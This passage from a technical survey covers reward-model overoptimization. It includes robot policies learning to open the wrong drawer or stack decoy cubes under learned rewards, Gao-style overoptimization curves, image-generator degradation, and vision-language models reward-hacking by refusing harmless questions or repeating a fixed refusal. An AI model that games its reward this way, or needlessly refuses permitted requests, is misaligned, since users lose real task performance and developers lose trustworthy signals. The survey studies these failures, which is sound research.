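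*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained models that score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a video with a different instruction or by cutting it short. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, frame $t$ has a progress target of $t/T$. The model also learns from comparisons between attempts, so it can use unscored recordings of failures.

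Training with these rewards can make real robots much better at a task. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm with rewards from RoboReward-8B, and its success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. It reached 90% with rewards from a human, but only 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. On a different task, Liang and colleagues raised success from 20% to 85% with Robometer, but only to 55% with the smaller RoboReward-4B. They attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

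### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in Robometer. They started with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer ended less than 54 mm open and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The simulator measured both distances, and the reward models had no access to them.

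The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the policy against different rewards, including the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also ran some of the resulting policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. The table shows changes in percentage points from the initial policy. In simulation, the initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. On the physical arm, it succeeded in 10.8% and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3%.

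| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +6.7 | +15.8 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five simulated runs that used Robometer as the reward, and by at most 4.1 points in the five that used the simulator's measure. Both sets of runs used the same task, initial policy and training algorithm, so the reward caused the difference.

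The physical test used three policies per reward, with 40 trials each. After training, the robots succeeded in 17.5% of trials with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's measure, a difference too small to detect reliably with 120 trials per reward. Success rates alone would have missed a larger difference in how often the robots opened the wrong drawer, which was 24.2% of trials with Robometer and 10.0% with the simulator's measure. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 4 to 25 points.

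### Why accuracy checks miss the failure

Developers often test a reward model by checking whether it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored well overall, with an AUROC of 0.850, but it was barely better than chance at separating successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUROC of 0.539.

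The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. Here 72 of 424 failures did, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Against the other failures, most of which made little progress, the AUROC was 0.914, and $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914$ gives 0.850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

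Luo and colleagues then rescored stored videos under different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", the average score for every kind of attempt fell below 0.02. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and attempts that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores therefore depended on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B also scored middle-drawer openings slightly higher under the top-drawer instruction, even though its training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

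Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy. In three simulated tasks, they trained robots against versions of a reward model ranging from off-the-shelf to fully fine-tuned. The more accurate versions produced higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.83. Both findings can be true. A robot learns little from a reward model that can't recognize progress, so greater accuracy should raise success. But Lee and colleagues measured only success, and in the drawer task success rose while the robot was also learning to open the wrong drawer.

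### Predicting which failures grow

Under the reweighting formula, light training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average reward of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes should therefore have become more common, and the low-scoring failures less common.

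Luo and colleagues observed this replacement directly in a second set of Robometer runs, which started from a different initial policy. They compared attempts with the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had neither succeeded nor opened the wrong drawer before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

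The stacking task was a harder test because the researchers fixed their predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for these two kinds of stack, not with the average of all attempts. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the lower of two positions, whichever cube it was. When a nearly red decoy was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. In this arrangement, training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%.

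With the two cubes swapped, target stacks received an average reward of 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to 88%. The reward model had the same bias, but now the bias favored the correct cube. Comparing decoy stacks with the average for all attempts, 0.34, would have wrongly predicted that decoy stacks would increase. To use the rule, a developer has to know which outcomes the policy chooses between.

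In the last arrangement, the target was back in the upper position, but the decoy was nearly red in some attempts and blue in others. Robometer scored blue decoy stacks very low. The policy chose positions in much the same way for both colors, and Robometer's average score across the colors was higher for the target's position. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that decoy stacks would not increase with either color, even though the attempts with the nearly red decoy, taken alone, should again have led to more of them. Training removed decoy stacks entirely.

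A developer can apply the rule without any training, by running the initial policy a few hundred times, labeling the outcomes and comparing their average scores. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole policy, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. But the rule can only test for failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

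Which failures increase also depends on the reward model. In a setup that required less compute, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise for the policy. Robometer clearly increased wrong-drawer failures in all five runs but never increased stacking of the blue decoy. LIV, an older reward that compares the final image with the instruction, increased blue-decoy stacking in all four runs but wrong-drawer failures in none of six. Training could also optimize the reward much further in this setup. In one Robometer run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4.

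### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by re-rendering each video with the unnamed objects put back. In the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61, so the rule predicted that wrong-drawer failures would not grow. After training on the new reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost exactly the same changes as after training on the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the new reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward.

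Two controls help show why this worked. When the researchers rendered the videos again without moving anything back, both tasks went wrong as before, so the reset made the difference, not the second rendering. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This made the robot worse at its task, because in 85 of its 88 successes the initial policy had nudged another drawer at least that far.

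The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and re-render the scene, and a list of the objects named in the instruction. The repair could also hide side effects. If a robot knocks over a glass while opening a drawer, the re-rendered video shows the glass upright, so the reward can't penalize the accident.

### False successes

Robots in the drawer task got better at opening the right drawer, but a simulated arm in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) did not improve at all. The arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, and its only reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the task was complete. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labeled the task complete as soon as the arm picked up the nut, and it missed some real successes.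 The robot has no incentive to place the nut if picking it up already earns the full reward.

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy was to rewrite the instruction before training. A second vision-language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers tested each one on a few successful demonstrations, cut off at every possible point. They kept a new wording if it improved

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

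where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The tiny weight on TPR reflects how much more harm false successes do. It also creates a trap, since a wording that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid this, the researchers repeated the search from different starting points and used the best result.

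*VLAW* (2026) reports a simpler fix for a reward model that answered "yes" too often. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8 considerably reduced false successes on 40 human-labeled attempts.

Neither fix is likely to be enough for the drawer task. Successful demonstrations contain no examples of the wrong drawer, and stricter thresholds help only if the reward model scores false successes lower than real ones. In the cheaper setup, Robometer gave a success probability above 0.6 to 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

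### Same video, different wording

Paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored 2,390 real robot recordings under an average of nine paraphrases each. One instruction was to pick up a radish and then put it in a pink bowl. The same video received opposite scores, 1 and 5, under that wording and a version beginning "After picking radish".

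The researchers counted a contradiction when a recording scored 1 or 2 with one paraphrase and 4 or 5 with another. The table shows how often this happened when the paraphrases replaced words with synonyms, and when they switched between describing the action and describing the desired result.

| Reward model | Synonyms | Action and result exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
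| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 11% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 9% |

These rates are higher than the chance that any single rewording changes the verdict, because one disagreement among several paraphrases is enough to count. For GPT-5.1, about 10% of the paraphrases that swapped action and result reversed the original judgment. The RoboReward models may have done better partly because Jeung and colleagues took their recordings from the same collections that RoboReward was trained on, although the specific tasks were new.

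Among reward models with similar average errors, those with fewer contradictions picked better recordings in best-of-N selection. A policy trained under one fixed instruction would not encounter the contradictions directly, but it could exploit any errors that the instruction's wording produces.

A reward model can score paraphrases consistently without measuring whether the robot followed the instruction. A model that ignored the name of the drawer would give the same score under every paraphrase of "open the middle drawer", but it would also reward opening the wrong one. RoboReward-8B is among the most consistent models in the table, yet training against it increased wrong-drawer failures.

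### What embodiment changes

An image generator can produce almost any arrangement of pixels, including ones no camera would record. A robot can only produce footage of what its body and the objects around it can physically do, so it can't use many of the exploits available to image models, such as tiny changes to every pixel. The exploits that remain tend to be recognizable actions, like blocking the camera, pulling the neighboring drawer, or picking up a nut without finishing the task. An observer who knows the task can identify these actions much more easily than a faint distortion in speech.

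Physics no longer provides this protection when developers train a robot in a learned world model instead of the real world. A world model is a network that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's actions. *WoVR* (2026) shows a case where a grasp succeeded in the generated video but failed in reality. Training on such videos rewards the policy for finding errors in the world model, so the policy regains some of an image generator's freedom from physical limits.

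Robotics also offers better gold rewards than most other modalities. Whether a drawer has opened by 54 mm does not depend on taste, unlike the quality of a picture or a voice. But an objective measure can still leave out something that matters, as the success rate did in the drawer task. Measurements on physical robots are also expensive. In an earlier test with 40 trials per policy, Luo and colleagues saw wrong-drawer failures rise from 22.5% to 37.5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Developers need learned rewards most for tasks where they have no simple way to measure success, so the tasks with the best gold rewards may not be typical.

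A robot's errors, such as spills, are also usually harder to undo than a chatbot's bad answers. Wrongly scoring one step as a success can also disrupt the steps that follow. In a two-stage task, Liang and colleagues used a reward model to determine when the robot should move on to the second stage. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. They attribute RoboReward's result to inaccurate rewards and unreliable transitions between stages.

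Robots can learn to exploit a reward even when the demands of physical trials keep training short. Lee and colleagues' arm learned to open its drawer within 6,000 control steps, and Liang and colleagues' single-stage training took at most 45 minutes. Training that changes a policy this quickly can also reinforce a reward's errors, as it did with RoboReward's high scores for the wrong object in the same short runs.

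## Does the overoptimization curve found in language appear elsewhere?

Robots learned to exploit their rewards within short training runs, so a developer would like to know in advance how far they can optimize a reward before results get worse. For language models, Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the rise and fall of the gold reward. If the same curve held for images, speech or robot actions, a developer could use a few lightly optimized runs to predict when to stop.

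### The curve in language

The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which is the score the 6-billion-parameter model gave the language model's answers.

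They measured distance from the base policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With the base policy's average gold reward set to zero, these formulas fitted best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ determines the early gain, and $b$ determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh it. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

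Suppose that $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.15$ for best-of-N, values chosen for illustration, with the gold reward measured in standard deviations. Taking the best of 10 samples raises the gold reward by 0.50. The gain peaks at 0.60 with about 150 samples, where the KL divergence is 4, and is still 0.57 with 1,000 samples. It returns to zero at a KL divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million samples. Best-of-N overoptimizes slowly because doubling the number of samples adds at most 0.7 to the KL divergence.

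The best evidence for the best-of-N formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then matched results for up to 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies had a smaller $b$. The researchers think the downturn occurs mainly because optimization produces outputs unlike those the proxy learned from.

The curve is an average over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. For example, when the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

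### Training directly on comparisons

The rise and fall also occurs in language models trained without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the exponential formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta^{-1}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A developer can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and directly train the policy on human choices. The policy then serves as its own reward model.

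Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven levels of optimization pressure. Their gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human one. This win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and many runs under weak KL constraints peaked after a quarter of the training data.

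Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted them about as well. So even within language, these results are stronger evidence that the curve rises and then falls as $d$ increases than that it follows one particular equation.

### How much optimization the data can support

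Neither formula includes the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit that does. They assume that the gold rewards of possible outputs are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has a KL budget of $K$ and learns from $M$ comparisons, its average gain over the base policy is at most

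$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first term limits how much a policy can improve while staying close to the base policy. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs and give no information about the rest, and the best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. The policy can gain nothing more once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$. In the best case, $p = 1$, this limit is a KL divergence of 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

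This limit levels off rather than falling, so it shows where more pressure stops being useful but not how much damage it then does. The experiments tested only the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of text answers. The highest gold reward grew almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy.

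The derivation does not depend on the outputs being text. If it holds for images or speech, a reward model trained on few comparisons should support less optimization there too. However, the derivation assumes that rewards are independent, which is doubtful in every modality because real reward models generalize from one output to similar ones.

### Same shape or same formula?

A rise followed by a fall also occurs outside language. It appeared in Clark and colleagues' pictures and in the ratings of the Korean voice that Shin and colleagues trained on human choices.

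This agreement is only qualitative, and a flawed proxy does not always produce the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes four possible patterns for selection among samples: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so it causes no decline.

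Quantitative agreement would mean that the same formula holds. A study could test this without knowing $a$ or $b$. Let $u$ be $d$ divided by its value at the peak. As a fraction of the peak gain, Gao and colleagues' formulas then become $u(2-u)$ for best-of-N and $u(1-\log u)$ for reinforcement learning, so each makes fixed predictions:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-N, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
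|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| double | 83% | 92% |
| four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

No one appears to have published a fit of either formula to the gold scores of an image generator. It is less clear whether anyone has tried this for speech, video or robots.

One obstacle to comparing the curves is that the KL divergence on the horizontal axis is harder to measure for image models. A language model gives the probability of a finished answer, but *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the KL divergence between a diffusion model's finished pictures has no closed form. Developers instead use an upper bound that adds up the divergence at every noise-removal step. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, similarly compare whole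 paths from noise to picture, because flow models' estimates of the final probabilities are unreliable. Two models can reach the same pictures by different paths, so the divergence between paths can grow while the pictures hardly change. A curve plotted against it could therefore have a different shape from Gao and colleagues' curve even if the underlying relation were the same.

### Selecting the best picture

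Best-of-N avoids this obstacle because its KL divergence depends only on the number of samples. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) came close to the necessary experiment in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*. They generated up to 500 images for each of 200 prompts with Infinity, a model that produces images as tokens, and found that the best score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. However, this curve describes the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for their own proxy scores.

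The same study also reports how other scores changed when one score chose the picture. Those other scores can serve as rough gold rewards:

| Score used to choose | Pictures per prompt | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetic Score | 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetic Score | 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
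| CLIPScore | 54 | 5.91 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| CLIPScore | 195 | 5.88 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| CLIPScore | 390 | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |

Selection by Aesthetic Score lowered both other scores, with no sign of an initial rise. Selection by CLIPScore lowered the Aesthetic Score in the same way. It raised ImageReward at first and then lowered it, but a drop of 0.04 over 200 prompts could easily be chance. The same generator can therefore show different curves depending on which scores serve as proxy and gold.

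The amount of proxy reward gained doesn't determine the damage either. Riise and colleagues also used beam search, which builds a picture from coarse to fine and keeps only the most promising partial versions. With 390 pictures per prompt, it raised the Aesthetic Score to 7.75, compared with 7.19 from simple selection. CLIPScore was the same for both methods, and ImageReward was higher with beam search, at 0.95.

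In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in FLUX.1, which generates pictures by removing noise. They searched for good starting noise with a budget of 96 pictures per prompt. Choosing pictures by Aesthetic Score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Choosing by CLIPScore lowered the Aesthetic Score to 5.68. They call this "verifier hacking", but in both cases the chosen pictures scored higher with a general grader based on Gemini, rising from 84 to about 86 out of 100. With that grader as the gold reward, the search had not yet overoptimized. They point out that selection leaves the generator unchanged, so each chosen picture is still one it would ordinarily produce.

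### Training an image generator

Changing the generator's parameters did more damage. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Flow-GRPO and FLUX.1 with a related algorithm, DanceGRPO. The gold reward was the average of HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that each base model scored 1. The last column shows the result for the paper's modified algorithm, which reached nearly the same proxy scores.

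| Base model and proxy reward | Proxy before and after | Gold after training | Gold with the modified algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion, text rendering | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion, PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1, text rendering | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

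The gold reward ended below its starting value in four of the five ordinary runs. We can't tell from these final scores whether it rose first, but Wang, Liang and colleagues describe picture quality deteriorating rapidly from around the middle of training, which agrees with the later part of Gao and colleagues' curve. This doesn't test the formula, because Wang, Liang and colleagues tracked the scores over training steps rather than KL divergence.

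In the PickScore run, the gold reward rose by 16%, but the pictures had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces. PickScore and two of the three gold scores are trained to predict human preferences between pictures, so they may miss the same flaws. A curve can therefore fail to turn down because the gold reward is too similar to the proxy. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own design, since their gold and proxy rewards were both language models.

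### A fault in the optimizer

Wang, Liang and colleagues trace much of the decline to the training algorithm, GRPO, which adjusts a policy using samples from a slightly older version of it. For each sample, GRPO computes an importance ratio, the sample's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. When a high-scoring sample's ratio passes a limit just above 1, a rule called clipping stops the update from making that sample even more likely, which keeps one lucky sample from changing the policy too much.

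In a flow model trained this way, each noise-removal step adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a predicted mean. If an update moves that mean by $\delta$, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the ratio $\rho$ for the step satisfies

$$\log\rho = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - \delta\cdot\epsilon,$$

with the sign of $\delta$ taken from the new mean to the old. The second term averages zero, but the first is always negative and pulls the ratios below 1. High-scoring samples then rarely reach the upper limit. In the Flow-GRPO run that the researchers examined, none did, so clipping never restrained the updates it was meant to restrain.

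The researchers present this as a difference between Gaussian noise and the discrete tokens of language models, but that explanation seems incomplete. The average log-ratio is negative for any policy that has changed, because it equals minus the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Exact ratios also average 1 over the old policy's samples in every modality. An average below 1 probably also depends on how the software combines the probabilities of the thousands of values in an image.

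The modified algorithm removes the negative term and makes the ratios and the size of the updates more even across denoising steps. It improved the gold reward in all five runs. It recovered all of the lost gold reward on FLUX.1, but only about a third with GenEval on Stable Diffusion. It also used a lower learning rate and a different clipping limit, which may account for some of the improvement. In a separate comparison on text rendering, correcting the average ratio alone considerably reduced the decline.

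The failed clipping is a separate problem from the flaw in the reward. GenEval doesn't measure most of what makes a picture good, whichever training algorithm is used, and the failed clipping lets training exploit that omission faster. Two studies with the same generator and reward could therefore find different curves because their software handles the ratios differently.

### Answering questions about pictures

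Vision-language models take in pictures but write text, so their output probabilities are as easy to compute as a chatbot's. Yao and colleagues trained such models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was correct.

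As training raised this reward in a 2-billion-parameter model, the judge's rating of its answers fell steadily, ending 0.98 points lower on a 10-point scale. The decline began immediately, whereas the curve found in language rises before it falls. When the researchers rewarded only the format of answers to questions about charts, the reward grew to 4.7 times its original value while accuracy grew to 1.1 times. The judge's rating fell there too, so the two possible gold rewards, accuracy and the judge's rating, moved in opposite directions.

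The first reward explains why a model might refuse harmless questions. About 36% of the training questions were risky. A model that couldn't tell them from harmless ones would earn an average of 0.12 points by refusing everything and lose 0.12 by answering everything. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word, which further favored a short refusal.

### Does a larger model overoptimize less?

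The share of answers that the judge classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% for the one with 32 billion. Most of that drop had occurred by 8 billion, where the rate was 19.1%. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size had almost no effect on overoptimization. Their models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger model gained less from optimization.

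These findings may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues measured how far the gold reward lagged behind the proxy at a given distance from the base policy. The other study measured a hacking rate, which is how often a model gives bad answers after training. A larger model may give fewer bad answers because it is better at recognizing a risky picture, so it can more often earn the reward without hacking.

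The average change in the judge's rating is closer to Gao and colleagues' measure, and it depended less on model size. It improved only from −0.98 to −0.64 as model size increased, and the 32-billion-parameter model still gave worse answers than before in 54.9% of cases. With a second reward that also compared answers with a reference, the average change showed no clear trend from the smallest model to the largest (+0.21, +0.48, +0.01 and +0.22), although the hacking rate fell from 25.5% to 11.9%.

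Yao and colleagues also tested a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question. Understanding the picture can't help a model earn this reward. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed at 48–53% with the GRPO algorithm and 67–68% with RLOO, but fell from 67% to 46% with DAPO. This suggests that greater size reduces hacking mainly when a more capable model can earn the reward by doing the task, though the DAPO result shows that the algorithm matters too.

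Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller language models overoptimized more. This also seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but the results can be reconciled because in direct training the policy is its own reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimization.

### Ignoring the video

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tracks a different failure through training. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, with a reward based mainly on correct answers. To measure how much it relied on the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and counted how often the model's answer stayed the same. That share rose from about 75–78% early in training to 91%.

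Xu then subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$, whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling. Raising $\lambda$ should have the opposite effect from raising optimization pressure, since it should make the model depend more on the video.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Accuracy was highest where the model depended least on frame order, so these results don't show a gold reward falling as the proxy rises. Xu interprets the lost accuracy as correct answers that the model had reached without really watching. But some questions may need only a single frame, and shuffling leaves every frame intact. The model may also have lost accuracy partly because the reward favored some wrong answers over right ones. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty cancels the 1 point for a correct answer in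 the right format if shuffling leaves the answer unchanged, while a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.1.

The penalty's effect also depended on when it was introduced. With $\lambda = 1$ from the start, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89% before falling to 67%. When Xu added the same penalty partway through an unpenalized run, it reduced the share to 60% if the rise had not yet begun, but left it at 78–88% if the rise was complete.

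In both unpenalized runs, the rise began around step 16 and was largely over by step 24. Gao and colleagues' formulas describe a smooth change with KL divergence, which training steps do not measure directly. Still, a developer extrapolating from the first 16 steps would have seen an almost flat line.

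## Is loss of diversity the same failure in every modality?

A generator can lose variety while its gold reward improves, so researchers have to measure variety separately. For example, training Stable Diffusion on PickScore made the faces it generated nearly identical even as its gold reward improved. Researchers use "mode collapse" for at least three problems with different causes.

### Three meanings of mode collapse

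The term became common with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce outputs that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real examples. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the output that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that output, the generator switches to another, and it may never cover the full range of the training data. In theory, though, the game has an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, so collapse in a GAN means that training has failed to reach its target.

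GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target distribution in reward fine-tuning can itself be narrow. Better optimization should therefore make a reward-tuned model's outputs less varied, whereas it should make a GAN's outputs more varied.

The third problem is in the preferences. If people choose conventional answers over unusual ones of equal quality, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give conventional answers higher scores. The trained model then produces conventional answers, even though the reward model and the optimizer both work correctly.

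Researchers also disagree about how narrow a policy must be to count as collapsed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same exponential formula as GX-Chen and colleagues. It proves that every output the base policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability, and treats this as avoiding mode collapse. But as in the earlier example, such an output can still be 500 million times less likely than another that scores only slightly higher, so no user would ever see it.

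### Why do chatbots repeat themselves?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

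These numbers need a baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so shared topic and format probably don't explain all of the similarity, and some of it is real repetition. We can't tell whether the models are unusually repetitive without comparing them with answers from people.

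One of the prompts asked for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label each comparison. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. They summarized the spread as an effective number of ideas,

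$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of idea $k$. Two equally common ideas give exactly 2. The answers that committed to a single metaphor gave 1.86, which looks like two clusters, but 85% of them used the river and the rest were scattered. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that the researchers tried.

Separate rewards could make each model's answers less varied without making different models give the same answer, so the similarity between models needs its own explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on text generated by other models, but say that the causes remain unclear. Another possibility is that the people who rate answers for different companies have similar tastes.

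Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose such a taste, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y).$$

Substituting this into the exponential formula gives

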